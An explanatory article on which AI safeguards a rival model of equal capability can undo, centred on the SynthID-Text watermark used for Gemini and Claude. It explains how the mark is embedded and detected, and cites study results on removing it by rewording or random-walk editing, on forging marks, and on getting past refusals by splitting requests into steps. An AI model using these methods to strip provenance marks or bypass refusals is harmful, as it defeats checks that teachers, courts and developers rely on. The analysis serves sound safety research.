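# Which AI safeguards can be undone by a model of equal capability

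## What it means for one model to undo another's safeguard

AI safeguards are measures that limit what a model will do for a user or let other people recognise what it has produced. Developers train models to decline harmful requests (refusal training) and try to remove selected knowledge from them through further training (unlearning). They use a separate model (an output classifier) to detect and block harmful answers. They also hide a statistical signal (a watermark) in text and images, and attach to each file a signed record of its origin and history (provenance metadata). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, lists a known weakness for almost every such technique.

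An attacker can now often use a second AI model about as capable as the guarded one. Some safeguards work only if the guarded model is more capable than the attacker's, while others depend on something that capability alone doesn't provide, such as a secret key. Telling them apart requires some background on how language models write and who holds them.

### Tokens, weights and fine-tuning

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, a study of attacks on text watermarks, give the standard account. The model takes in the prompt and everything it has written so far, and computes a score ℓ(v), called a logit, for every token v in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

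P(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(u)), where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

If there were only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. A sampling rule picks one token, commonly at random according to these probabilities, and the software adds it to the text. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

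At many steps in generating text, several tokens would work about equally well. A text watermark uses a secret key to bias the choice among them. Another model that rewords the passage makes those choices again without the key.

The scores come from a neural network, a web of simple calculating units. Numbers called weights, or parameters, set the strength of the connections between units, and training adjusts these numbers. The long first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, costs far less. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples written by a stronger model. Developers instil much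 of a model's good behaviour, including refusals, through fine-tuning, and anyone else who has the weights can also fine-tune the model cheaply.

### Open-weight and hosted models

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts a release as open if the weights are public, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers and answers users' requests from there. Some arrangements fall in between, such as when a developer lets customers fine-tune a hosted model through an interface without giving them the weights.

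*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. Anyone running the model can trivially switch off a filter that sits outside it. The developer can no longer watch for misuse, check who its customers are, cut off users or recall the model. In the paper's example, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, learned from outside testers that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and restored the old one. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

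Watermarks have the same problem. The developer of a hosted model can add the watermark during sampling, which happens on the developer's own machines. With open weights, the user controls sampling, so, as *OpenMarkX* (2025) explains, the developer has to build the watermark into the weights. Fine-tuning can then alter it.

Not every download is dangerous. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, so for now the risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers.

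### Removing, getting past, making irrelevant

"Undoing" a safeguard can mean three different acts. Suppose a school gives its pupils a hosted chatbot that declines to write whole essays and watermarks everything it writes.

Removal takes a safeguard out of a particular output, as when a pupil has a different chatbot reword a watermarked passage, or out of a copy of a model's weights, as when somebody fine-tunes an open-weight model. Large technology companies and small start-ups use social media to promote tools for fooling teachers and AI detectors, according to The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026).

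A classmate leaves the watermark alone and gets around the rule on essays by asking for an outline and then for each paragraph as a separate exercise. The refusal training is intact and still stops blunter requests, but it didn't stop this pupil. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same pattern in serious misuse, where users sometimes obtain harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

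The easiest way for a pupil to get around the school's safeguards is to use another company's chatbot, which has no rule against essays and no watermark. The school's safeguards remain intact, but they don't apply to that chatbot. A model used in this way is called a rival model. It is about as capable as the defender's model, and the defender does not control it, whether it is open-weight or run by another developer.

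The three cases need separate treatment because their remedies have little in common. Against removal, a developer can make the signal harder to remove or keep a copy of the original for comparison. Someone trying to get past a hosted model's refusals has to do it on the developer's servers, where failed attempts can accumulate in the logs and a patch reaches every user at once. When the pupil uses a rival model, the school's supplier can't observe the use or patch the model.

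### Equal at what?

Capability parity holds when the attacker can use a model about as capable as the guarded one at the task that matters for the attack. A general ranking of models can be badly misleading about parity because it doesn't isolate that task.

Rewriting a paragraph well takes less capability than writing it, because the content, order and argument are already there and only the wording has to change. *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (2024) tested small rewriting models on watermarked text, including text from a model with 70 billion parameters. A rewriter with 7 billion parameters, tuned for the task, evaded detection 97.3% of the time, and its rewrites scored slightly higher for quality than ChatGPT-3.5's. Untuned rewriters evaded detection between 62% and 86% of the time. An attacker can therefore use a model that equals the guarded one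 for this purpose but is weaker at almost everything else.

Getting past refusals seems to require more capability. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target. Attackers did well when they were at least as capable as the target, but lost their effectiveness once the target surpassed them.

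Judging an answer may be easier than producing it. This matters because an attacker who alters an output by trial and error needs some way to tell whether a change has ruined it. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked each step of their own solutions to hard, open-ended mathematics problems, and human annotators determined which steps were correct. All three models judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had solved correctly. A plausible reason, given in *The Future of Facts* (2026), is that a verdict is a choice between a few tokens, such as "true" and "false", while an answer is a long sequence in which every step adds difficulty. The same paper cites evidence that models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match it.

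Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 checking models with 15 answering models and found that how well a checker caught wrong answers depended strongly on how capable the answering model was. Stronger models made fewer of the surface-level errors that are easiest to spot. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that when a question has many correct answers, producing one of them can be easier than judging a borderline case. For example, most people could write a passable limerick more easily than they could decide whether someone else's borderline attempt counts as one.

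Whether a weak judge is good enough for an attacker depends on the task, and probably on how subtle the damage is. Defenders can use weak judges too. An output classifier is a judge, so where judging is easy, a defender can guard a large model with a smaller one.

### The defender's four advantages

Apart from computing power, a defender can have four advantages over an attacker: a more capable model, a secret, control of access, and records. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google's image watermark, characterizes attackers in similar terms: how much of the system they can reach, which secrets they hold, how many queries the system allows them, and how much computing power they have.

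A more capable model has an advantage when it has to outwit another model, for example by recognizing a disguised request. The advantage lasts only as long as the gap in capability does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that, at the start of 2026, the leading hosted models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight models on prominent tests.

Some safeguards rely on a secret, usually a cryptographic key, which an attacker does not learn merely by being smarter. Li and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who has neither the key nor the weights of the watermarked model, though the attacker may be able to send the model requests. Skill can still help, because some attacks involve collecting watermarked text and inferring from it which tokens the key favours.

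Access control covers the weights, the number of queries and the accounts people use to make them. Gowal and colleagues mention limiting how often people can query the watermark detector and giving the watermarking software only to trusted customers. A developer can suddenly lose this advantage if someone steals the weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

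Records are information the developer keeps about past outputs. Gowal and colleagues at Google explored storing a compact numerical fingerprint of each generated image in an internal database, so that they could later search for a match. An attacker can alter the image but not the database. Storage is expensive, and false matches increase as the database grows, so they expect to keep fingerprints only for a limited period. They see the method as a complement to the watermark, because the two tend to fail in different ways.

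Equal capability removes only one of the defender's four advantages, the better model. A safeguard that relies on that advantage alone should therefore fail against an equal opponent. If a safeguard relies on a key, access or records, the outcome depends on whether the attack has to overcome that advantage. The pupil who had a passage reworded never needed the key, and a school that logged every conversation with its own chatbot would still learn nothing about an essay from another company's.

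### Undone does not mean useless

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it was putting invisible watermarks into text from its model Claude. Removal tools appeared within days, including a project with more than 4,500 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026). Many of them stripped out metadata or hidden characters. But the watermark was in the choice of words, so only substantial rewriting would remove it, and the developer of one tool admitted that his did not yet do this. Buyers could not check whether the tools worked, because Anthropic had not released its detection method, so some people who cleaned their text were presumably still submitting marked text.

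A watermark that a competent rewriter can remove may still catch careless or badly equipped users, who may well be the majority. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that many users of open-weight models have neither the skill nor the motive to remove the safeguards, and that the concern is the few who are highly motivated.

Removing a watermark can also damage the text. Li and colleagues compared five general removal attacks and counted an attack as successful only if the text was still of acceptable quality. On their main set of prompts, the attack that erased the most watermarks did worse than plain rewriting by a language model under this measure. The result offers some reassurance about crude tools but very little about a capable rival model, because such a model is good at plain rewriting.

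Developers often aim only to make attacks difficult. Gowal and colleagues call perfect security impossible and try to make the key attacks as difficult and expensive as they can. Casper and colleagues likewise hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic goal is to make doing so burdensome. Even a few months' delay helps if the developer uses the time to patch a hosted model, or if the people at risk use it to prepare.

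Making a safeguard harder to undo gives more protection when the work of undoing it has to be repeated. Someone who removes watermarks from essays has to do that work for every essay, while someone who fine-tunes the refusals out of an open-weight model does it once and, as Tse and colleagues point out, can then pass the altered copy to many others.

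## SynthID-Text, the watermark in Gemini's and Claude's writing

SynthID-Text is a text watermark that Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024 and uses in its Gemini models. Claude's watermark is a version of it that Anthropic adopted to comply with European Union rules on marking AI-generated content. Anthropic announced the watermark on a help page published on 10 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026), and explained the method four days later in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). The help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, now lists 19 Claude models whose text carries the mark.

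When several next words are equally acceptable, a language model ordinarily picks one using a random number. SynthID-Text instead uses a number computed from a secret key and the few preceding words. Someone who has the key can later check whether a passage's words fit the choices the key would have produced.

### Choosing words by tournament

Anthropic illustrates the idea with a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 50%, "overcast" 30% and "wet" 20%. SynthID-Text first gives each candidate a set of scores, each 0 or 1. A function computes these scores from the key, the preceding tokens and the candidate. They look like coin flips to anyone without the key, but the same inputs always produce the same scores. The open-source version that Li and colleagues tested uses the four preceding tokens and gives each candidate 30 scores.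 Anthropic's explainer does not give Claude's settings.

The candidates then compete. In principle, the software draws a large number of entries according to the model's probabilities, so that "grey" makes up about half of them, and pairs them off. In each pair the entry with the higher first score goes through, with a coin toss to settle ties. The second round uses the second score, and so on until one word is left. Thirty rounds would need more than a billion entries (2³⁰), so in practice the software calculates how each round changes the probabilities:

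P′(v) = P(v) × (1 + g(v) − q)

Here g(v) is the word's score in this round, and q is the combined probability of all the words that score 1.

If "overcast" scores 1 in the first round and the other two words score 0, then q is 0.3, and the probability of "overcast" rises from 30% to 51%, while "grey" falls from 50% to 35% and "wet" from 20% to 14%. Different preceding words would give different scores, and "grey" might gain instead. Over all possible scores, g(v) and q both average one half, so the bracket averages 1 and every word keeps its original probability on average, which is why readers shouldn't notice anything. Google DeepMind also tried the watermark on part of Gemini's live traffic and, as Anthropic reports, found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

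The method works only when the model has more than one plausible next word. In the first round, the winning word scores 1 with an average probability of 0.75 − 0.25 × Σ P(v)², where the sum runs over the candidates. This is about 66% for the three weather words. If the model is certain of the next word, the sum is 1 and the probability is 50%, the same as for unmarked text. Later rounds usually add less because the earlier ones have concentrated the probability on fewer words.

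The watermark can act only where the model has a choice of words, and most of the limits that Anthropic states follow from this. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", for example, only "Mathematica" will do. Factual passages therefore carry a sparser mark, and so does code, except in parts such as comments. If Claude only corrects the grammar of a text, the mark can appear only in the few words it changes. A translation by Claude can carry the mark throughout, because Claude chooses every word.

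### Reading the mark

The detector checks a passage by recomputing the scores of the tokens in it and averaging them. Unmarked text should average about 0.5. In *Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026), a study of attacks on three watermarks, unmarked texts averaged 0.501 and texts with the SynthID mark averaged 0.563.

The gap is small, so the detector needs many scores. A 200-token passage with 30 scores per token has 6,000. If the scores behave like independent coin flips, the average for unmarked text has a standard deviation of 0.5/√6,000, or about 0.0065. An average of 0.52 is then 3.1 standard deviations above chance, which roughly one unmarked passage in 1,000 would reach. Repeated phrases produce the same scores again, which breaks the independence assumption, so the detector that Li and colleagues used skips repeated contexts. Short passages are harder to classify because they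 have fewer scores, and at 50 tokens the standard deviation doubles to 0.013.

Editing removes a larger share of the watermark than the share of words it changes. Each score depends on a token and the four before it, so changing any of the five makes the score random. If someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random, only about 24% of the scores survive (0.75⁵). The passage that scored 3.1 standard deviations above chance now scores about 0.7 above it, which is too little to distinguish it from unwatermarked text. Because the noise in the average score shrinks only with the square root of the length, the edited text would have to be about 18 times as long, or some 3,600 tokens, to restore the original confidence.

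The watermark can be stronger in real passages than in this example. A 200-token text with an average score of 0.563 starts almost 10 standard deviations above chance and would still be 2.3 above chance after the same edit. The location of the changes also matters. Rewriting a single block of 50 tokens spoils the scores of those tokens and the next four, so about 73% of the scores survive. Anthropic accordingly expects light editing to leave some of the watermark and a complete rewrite to remove it.

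Anthropic adds that it is debatable whether completely rewritten text still counts as AI-generated. That is fair when a person does the rewriting, but when another AI model does it, the text is as AI-generated as before and has only lost Claude's watermark.

But the model that rewrites a text may add its own watermark. A passage that Claude rewrites gets a new Claude mark. Other major developers have signed the same EU code and are introducing watermarks, so a rival hosted model may add its developer's mark, which Anthropic's key cannot detect. A user who wants no mark would probably use an open-weight model, where the user controls the sampling.

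### What rewriting does in practice

Li and colleagues measured this on text from three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They aimed to set the detector to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked texts. Then they had a language model, without the key or any feedback from the detector, reword each marked passage while keeping its meaning. Another model graded the results, and passages that scored at least 3 out of 5 counted as acceptable. The ranges below cover the three open-weight models.

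| Prompts | Texts in which the detector first found the mark | Share of those that lost it | Share of all texts that lost a detected mark and stayed acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing web text (C4) | 93–99% | 81–97% | 76–85% |
| Book reports | 82–99% | 92–94% | 70–74% |
| Questions and instructions (Dolly) | 46–67% | 98–100% | 44–60% |

The last row is the watermark's worst result, even though fewer texts lost a detected mark. The detector had found fewer marks to begin with, and rewriting removed nearly all of them. Li and colleagues do not explain why it found fewer before rewriting. Answers to questions may be shorter or more factual than continued web text, and either would make the mark harder to detect.

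No human judged the quality of the rewrites, which is a weakness of the study, but the result doesn't depend heavily on the grade required. For two of the three models, raising that grade from 3 to 4 lowered the success rate on web text from 85% to 77%. Erasing the watermark is evidently easier than keeping the text good. A different attack on the same two models' texts, which swapped individual tokens, erased 186 of 191 detected watermarks but left only 49 of those texts acceptable.

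### Whether a better rewriter helps

Li and colleagues do not name their rewriting model and say only that every model in the study ran locally, so their results cannot show how much the rewriter's capability matters. Other studies used rewriters of very different capability.

Ng and colleagues attacked SynthID-Text with weak tools. Their most successful attack used Pegasus, an older paraphrasing model, and worked on only 14% of texts. The figure is low partly because they counted an attack as a success only if the average score fell below 0.5. Unmarked text averages 0.501, so even an attack that removed the watermark completely would count as a failure about half the time.

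Watermarked texts rewritten by Pegasus still had an average score of 0.538, so more than half of the excess over unmarked text remained. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the average to 0.510, close to that of unmarked text, but raised grammatical errors from about 2 per text to 24. An attacker with tools this weak seems to have to choose between leaving much of the watermark in place and spoiling the text.

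*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) quotes results from an earlier benchmark, WaterPark, in which moderate paraphrasing cut detection of SynthID-Text from 99.8% to 49.8%. A single rewrite by ChatGPT brought detection of every watermark in the benchmark below 30%.

*VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the best comparison for the top of the range. It did not test SynthID-Text, but most of the watermarks it did test also use a key and the preceding tokens to favour some words over others. It gave the same texts and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo and the far newer GPT-5.6 Luna. With the detector set to a nominal false positive rate of 1%, detection of its own watermark, also called VOW, fell below 10% after either model's rewrite, so the stronger model had little room to improve on GPT-3.5 Turbo's removal. The two sets of rewrites also stayed about equally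 close to the originals in meaning, by an automatic measure.

Together, these results suggest that capability matters a great deal only up to a threshold, where the rewriter can change most of the wording and still produce good prose. Extra capability beyond that makes almost no difference. The threshold appears to be low, which fits the earlier finding about a tuned rewriter with 7 billion parameters. Many models far weaker than Claude or Gemini can produce a competent paraphrase.

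Some doubt remains about long or specialised texts, because these experiments mostly used passages of a few hundred tokens from fairly small models and checked quality automatically. Rewording a subtle legal argument without damaging it may take a much better model than rewording a book report. The rewording would remove the watermark even if it damaged the argument, but the attacker might not want the resulting text.

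SynthID-Text might survive rewriting better if it used fewer preceding tokens. In Luan and colleagues' tests, a version of VOW that used one preceding token kept the most signal after rewriting, though its detection rate still fell below 10%. A version that used four, as the open-source SynthID-Text does, kept almost none. But a shorter context would also make the pattern easier to steal, because it is easier to compile a reusable table of the words the key makes more likely.

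Another approach ties the mark to the meaning of the preceding text instead of its exact words. Li and colleagues tested one such watermark, SIR. On web text, the detector found it in only 55–91% of passages, and rewriting then removed 69–96% of the marks it had found. A 2024 theorem implies that, under certain assumptions, no watermark can withstand every attack that preserves quality.

### When the detector misses the mark before any attack

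Tamim and Khan asked whether a watermark could serve as evidence in court. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reword SynthID-marked text from Gemma-2-9b, a model six times as large. When the detector had found the mark in the original text, rewording removed it in 58 of 59 cases.

The 59 rewrites are a smaller sample than the number suggests, because they were repeated rewrites of only six texts. Those six were the only ones of the 30 original texts in which the detector found the watermark before any rewriting, a detection rate of 20%. Li and colleagues recorded rates of 93–99% on web text with an implementation from the same open-source toolkit.

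Two differences in design probably account for most of the gap. Tamim and Khan's texts were only 50 tokens long, or two to three sentences. Their detector also reported a watermark only for scores above 0.53 and labelled scores between 0.47 and 0.53 uncertain, while the thresholds in Li and colleagues' study were between 0.51 and 0.52. All 24 missed texts scored in the uncertain range. The 20% is therefore weak evidence about full-length essays, though it supports Anthropic's warning about short passages.

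Tamim and Khan kept 236 of the small rewriter's attempts, out of as many as 450. They discarded rewrites that strayed too far from the original in meaning or length, or that changed too little. An attacker with such a model would also have to throw away many bad drafts, but this would be practical because drafts cost almost nothing to generate.

Their most troubling result is that the detector flagged text produced without the watermarked model. It flagged 10 of 184 reworded versions of human-written text (5.4%), including a standard typing-test sentence. Under the coin-flip assumption, the false-positive rate should be about 1% at a threshold of 0.53 on 50 tokens. The sample is small and contains many versions of the same texts, so the true rate is uncertain. But US federal courts ask whether a scientific method has a known error rate, and it is hard to claim one when the rate varies this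 much with length, threshold and wording.

None of these studies tested Google's or Anthropic's production detectors, which may well perform better. Anthropic says its detector only estimates how likely it is that Claude was involved, and can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

### Putting a mark on somebody else's text

An attacker may also want the opposite result, a text that carries a developer's mark although the developer's model did not write it. The simplest way requires no attack on the watermark, because anyone can ask Claude to translate or rework a human author's essay, and the result will carry a genuine mark. That copy would be misleading evidence against the author, even though the detector had made no mistake.

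Forging a mark without using the developer's model is harder and depends much more on access than on capability. Luan and colleagues assumed a detector that lets the user check whether the key favours a given word in a given context. If the key favours half of all words, a forger choosing between two candidates at each step will find at least one favoured word 75% of the time. With this method, all 1,000 of their forged texts passed a test designed to accept one unmarked text in 100,000, and the prose was only slightly less natural than ordinary watermarked text. The forger needed a small language model and about 1.5 queries per token.

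Li and colleagues forged KGW, an older watermark that raises the probability of a secret "green" part of the vocabulary, by querying the watermarked model. One method used about 20,000 queries and produced texts that the detector accepted 98–100% of the time, although only 47–64% were both accepted and of adequate quality. A second method, which used an existing collection of 30,000 samples, failed almost completely.

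Neither team tried to forge SynthID-Text. A developer can make forgery harder by limiting who can query the detector and by returning only an overall score, although comparing the scores of two nearly identical texts may still reveal the same information.

### The case for keeping the watermark

The attack studies measure what happens when someone tries to remove the watermark, not how often people try. If 90% of users left the text alone, a detector that caught nearly all of their longer passages would be useful for estimating how much AI-written text a website receives. It would be much less useful for catching determined cheats, because they would be among the 10% who rewrote the text.

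The developers' replies are strongest where nobody has a reason to remove the mark. Luan and colleagues designed VOW for an organisation that wants to know which of its own reports or records came from an AI model. These documents are often confidential, so the organisation may not want to show them to the model's developer. VOW encrypts the queries so that the developer's server can apply its key without seeing the text. The server also returns a proof that it used the right key. VOW detected the mark in 99.4% of intact, marked passages of 200 tokens, and raised six false alarms on a million unmarked texts.

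In 2023 Krishna and colleagues proposed a more direct defense against rewriting, which compares meaning instead of wording. The developer stores what its model writes and, when someone submits a suspicious text, searches those records for an answer with the same meaning. A rewriter normally tries to preserve the meaning, so a more capable one that does this more faithfully might even make the match easier to find.

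This defence is likely to produce more false matches as the collection grows, as with Google's fingerprints for images. Thousands of students may ask for an essay on the same novel, and many of the answers will resemble one another and the essays of students who wrote their own. A result from 2023 may therefore not apply to a service that now produces far more text. An attacker can also reorganise the argument, merge several answers or add original material, though this takes more work. The developer of an open-weight model has no record of what other people generate with it.

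Privacy may be the larger obstacle. The watermark contains no information about the user, and Anthropic says nobody can trace it to a person, organisation or chat. But searching stored answers requires the company to keep the answers it gave customers, and a match leads to a particular conversation. The person making the enquiry also has to hand over the text. VOW's encryption would not solve this, because it works on short token sequences, not on meaning.

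For now, Anthropic also benefits from restricting access to its detector. Its help page describes a private preview for regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and similar bodies, and for some businesses that must check their own Claude output. The sellers of August's removal tools therefore generally still can't test them. Some early customers may have had no watermark to remove, since on 14 August Anthropic was still describing it as a feature of future models.

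Restricting access to the detector makes it harder to confirm that the watermark is gone, but no harder to remove it. In Li and colleagues' tests, the rewriting model never consulted the detector. A user who has a competent rival model reword the whole passage can reasonably expect, without checking, that the mark is gone. The restriction mainly hampers people who want to change as little of the text as possible, and forgers, who depend on the detector's answers. It also means that a teacher whose school has no access, or a reader who wants to know where an article came from, can't check for the mark.

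## The proof that strong watermarks are impossible

Rewriting removes SynthID-Text's watermark because the mark lies in the exact sequence of words. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that an attacker can remove any watermark with a low false positive rate if they can judge the quality of an answer and make small changes to it. This includes watermarks hidden deeper in the text, such as in the names of a story's characters or the order of an essay's arguments, and those not yet invented.

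### Strong and weak watermarks

A watermark is strong if no efficient attacker can erase it without a significant loss of quality. An efficient attacker uses a feasible amount of computation, which rules out trying every possible text. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as edits to at most a certain share of the words. Weak watermarks can still help keep AI-generated text out of training data, for example.

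Earlier attacks tried to preserve the meaning of the marked text, but Zhang and colleagues require only that the new text be as good a response to the same prompt. For a student who asked a chatbot for an essay on the causes of the First World War, a different essay that would get the same grade is just as useful. This looser requirement makes the theorem so general. If a story's watermark is hidden in its characters' names, a paraphrase would leave it untouched, but an attacker who only needs an equally good story can change the names. If the prompt had fixed the names, the attacker couldn't change them, but the developer couldn't have hidden a mark in them either.

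In the proof, the attacker has two "oracles", meaning tools whose inner workings don't matter to the argument. The quality oracle scores an answer to a prompt between 0 and 1. The perturbation oracle makes a random change to an answer, with at least some fixed probability that the quality doesn't drop. That probability can be small, so most changes may lower the quality.

### A random walk over good answers

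Suppose a prompt has 1,000 good answers, the detector flags 10 of them, and the watermarked model always gives one of the 10. The attacker makes a small random change to that answer and checks the result with the quality oracle. If the result is worse than the original answer, the attacker discards the change and tries another. Otherwise the attacker makes the next change to the new text. Repeating this produces a random walk from one good answer to another.

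Early in the walk, the text still resembles the original and may well carry the mark. After enough steps, the walk has "mixed", meaning the probability of being at any particular answer hardly depends on where the walk began. If all 1,000 answers are then equally likely, the attacker has a 1% chance of ending on a flagged one.

The developer can't solve this by flagging more answers. A detector that flagged 500 of the 1,000 answers could wrongly flag about half of the good answers that people wrote themselves.

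A secret key doesn't stop the attack either. The key determines which 10 answers the detector flags, but the random changes and quality scores don't depend on the key, so the walk in effect picks its final answer independently of it. If every answer has at most a 1% chance of being flagged when the developer draws a key at random, so does the walk's final answer. This holds even if the walk ends at some answers more often than others.

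If the walk mixes fully, the attacker's chance of success is close to 1 minus the false positive rate, which is the best anyone can achieve without the key. The basic version of the theorem guarantees only about half of this, or 45% for a false positive rate of 10%, because its assumptions cover only answers of at least median quality. An extended version approaches 90% by applying the same assumptions to nearly all answers.

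The cost depends on how fast the walk mixes. If mixing takes 500 accepted changes and half of all changes keep the quality, the attacker has to try about 1,000. For the number of accepted changes, Zhang and colleagues use a standard bound, which is proportional to

1/(1 − g) × log(1/(π × δ))

Here π is the long-run probability of the least likely answer, δ is how far from fully mixed the walk can be when the attacker stops, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the walk depends on its past. The number of good answers matters little. With 10¹⁰⁰ equally likely answers and a δ of 1%, the logarithm is only about 235. But a g of 0.999 multiplies that by 1,000, and nobody can calculate g for real text.

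### How capable the attacker has to be

Zhang and colleagues argue that both oracles require less capability than writing the original answer does. The perturbation oracle can be a weak model that fills in a few missing words, since the quality oracle will reject its mistakes. For the quality oracle, they rely on the idea that checking an answer is easier than generating one. An attacker could even ask the watermarked model to judge the changes. *Watermarking in the Sand*, a blog post by Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023), points out that a yes-or-no verdict is too short to carry a watermark, so the developer can't prevent this use by watermarking the verdicts.

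Zhang and colleagues conclude that progress in AI favours the attacker, because better models make better judges and editors but don't make it any easier to embed a watermark. They illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a prompt has N good answers and the user adds an arbitrary numerical condition that only about one in N satisfies. Roughly one answer remains, so a model that obeys the instruction can't hide a mark in its choice of answer. Models in 2023 couldn't follow such instructions. This might be impractical even for a far better model, because finding the right answer could take about N attempts unless the condition has some structure to exploit. But less extreme instructions could still leave the model fewer answers to choose from.

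### The experiments of 2023

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three text watermarks. They had the 7-billion-parameter open-weight model Llama 2 continue news articles, mostly for 200 tokens. An older model, T5, then repeatedly replaced short stretches of the text. A small model trained on human preferences judged each change, and GPT-3.5 checked for basic errors.

One of the watermarks was KGW, whose "green" words change with the preceding text. Unigram is a variant designed to survive limited editing. EXP ties the model's choices to a stored sequence of random numbers. The detection scores below are given as the number of standard deviations above what the detector expects from unmarked text. A threshold of 1.645 would wrongly flag about 5% of unmarked texts.

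| Watermark | Average detection score before | Average detection score after | Quality compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.088 |
| Unigram | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.081 |
| EXP | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.068 |

GPT-4 scored quality by comparing each text before and after the attack. It gave +1 if it strongly preferred the attacked version, −1 if it strongly preferred the original, and 0 otherwise. An average of −0.088 is a small loss, but slight preferences count as 0, so the scores could miss many small defects. The averages also cover only successful attacks.

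In a control test, T5 wrote 40 continuations by itself, and GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama 2's version every time. This supports the claim about capability, because T5 could help remove the watermark from texts far better than any it could write.

The experiments don't show that the walks had mixed. Fully mixed texts should have an average detector score of about 0, but the KGW texts still averaged 1.63. Zhang and colleagues stopped some of the walks when the score fell below the detection threshold, which requires more access than the theorem gives the attacker. Edelman and colleagues called the attack a "proof of concept" and said it did not work perfectly or very efficiently.

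### Testing the assumptions

Some prompts, such as a request for the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format, may have only one good answer. The attacker then has no other good answer to move to, but the developer can't watermark the answer either. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that a watermark needs a large set of good answers, just as their attack does. That seems right, but the attack also has to be able to get from one good answer to another by small steps.

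Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, doubt that this is always possible. *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* would both be good responses to a request for a story, but most stories halfway between them would be muddled. Good answers may therefore form separate "islands", and an attacker who rejects every bad draft couldn't cross from one to another.

They also tested whether walks mix in practice. For each prompt they took two starting texts and changed one of them, either by replacing words up to 1,000 times or by rewriting the whole document up to 100 times. They then asked language models which of the two texts the result came from. The models identified the correct text in all 4,555 tests. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was enough for 98.8% of them, and stronger models resolved the rest.

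This is good evidence that the walks had not mixed, but weaker evidence that the watermarks were safe. A story can keep its plot long after its wording has changed, so it can still be traced to its origin. Mixing is enough to remove any watermark, but one that depends on short runs of words may disappear long before the walk mixes.

The judge's errors are probably the more serious difficulty. Harel-Canada and colleagues compared automatic judges with 795 human verdicts they had collected on edited texts. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o tuned for the task, scored 77.4% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Such errors accumulate over a long walk. If each accepted change had an independent 2% chance of doing damage that the judge missed, only 13% of texts would be undamaged after 100 changes.

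In the full attacks on three watermarks, the walks removed the mark from 26% of texts on average. After human reviewers rejected the texts that had become worse, the estimate fell to about 10%. These averages cover seven ways of editing, some of which hardly ever worked. An attacker would choose a good one, and the best for each watermark succeeded on 18%, 23% and 49% of texts after human review. The reviewers were ten volunteers who saw at most 20 attacked texts for each combination of watermark and editing method, so the figures for individual combinations are rough.

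Li and colleagues tested an adapted version of Zhang and colleagues' attack on SynthID-Text. On web text, it removed 82–88% of the watermarks that the detector had found, without querying the detector. But an automatic grader rejected nearly half of the texts that lost a detected watermark, and only 42–47% of all texts both lost one and stayed acceptable. This combined rate was lower for answers to questions and instructions (15–37%) and for book reports (8–26%).

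The target for these walks was only a few dozen accepted changes, far too few to make the result independent of the original. The walks still removed most of the marks, which supports the view that a word-based watermark can disappear well before a walk mixes. As a practical attack on SynthID-Text, however, the random walk is clearly worse than having a language model reword the text once, which succeeded on 76–85% of the same kind of text.

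### When the attacker's model is just as good

Harel-Canada and colleagues note that the attack is interesting only if the attacker's model is much weaker than the watermarked one. Someone with an equally good model could ignore the watermarked answer and generate a new one.

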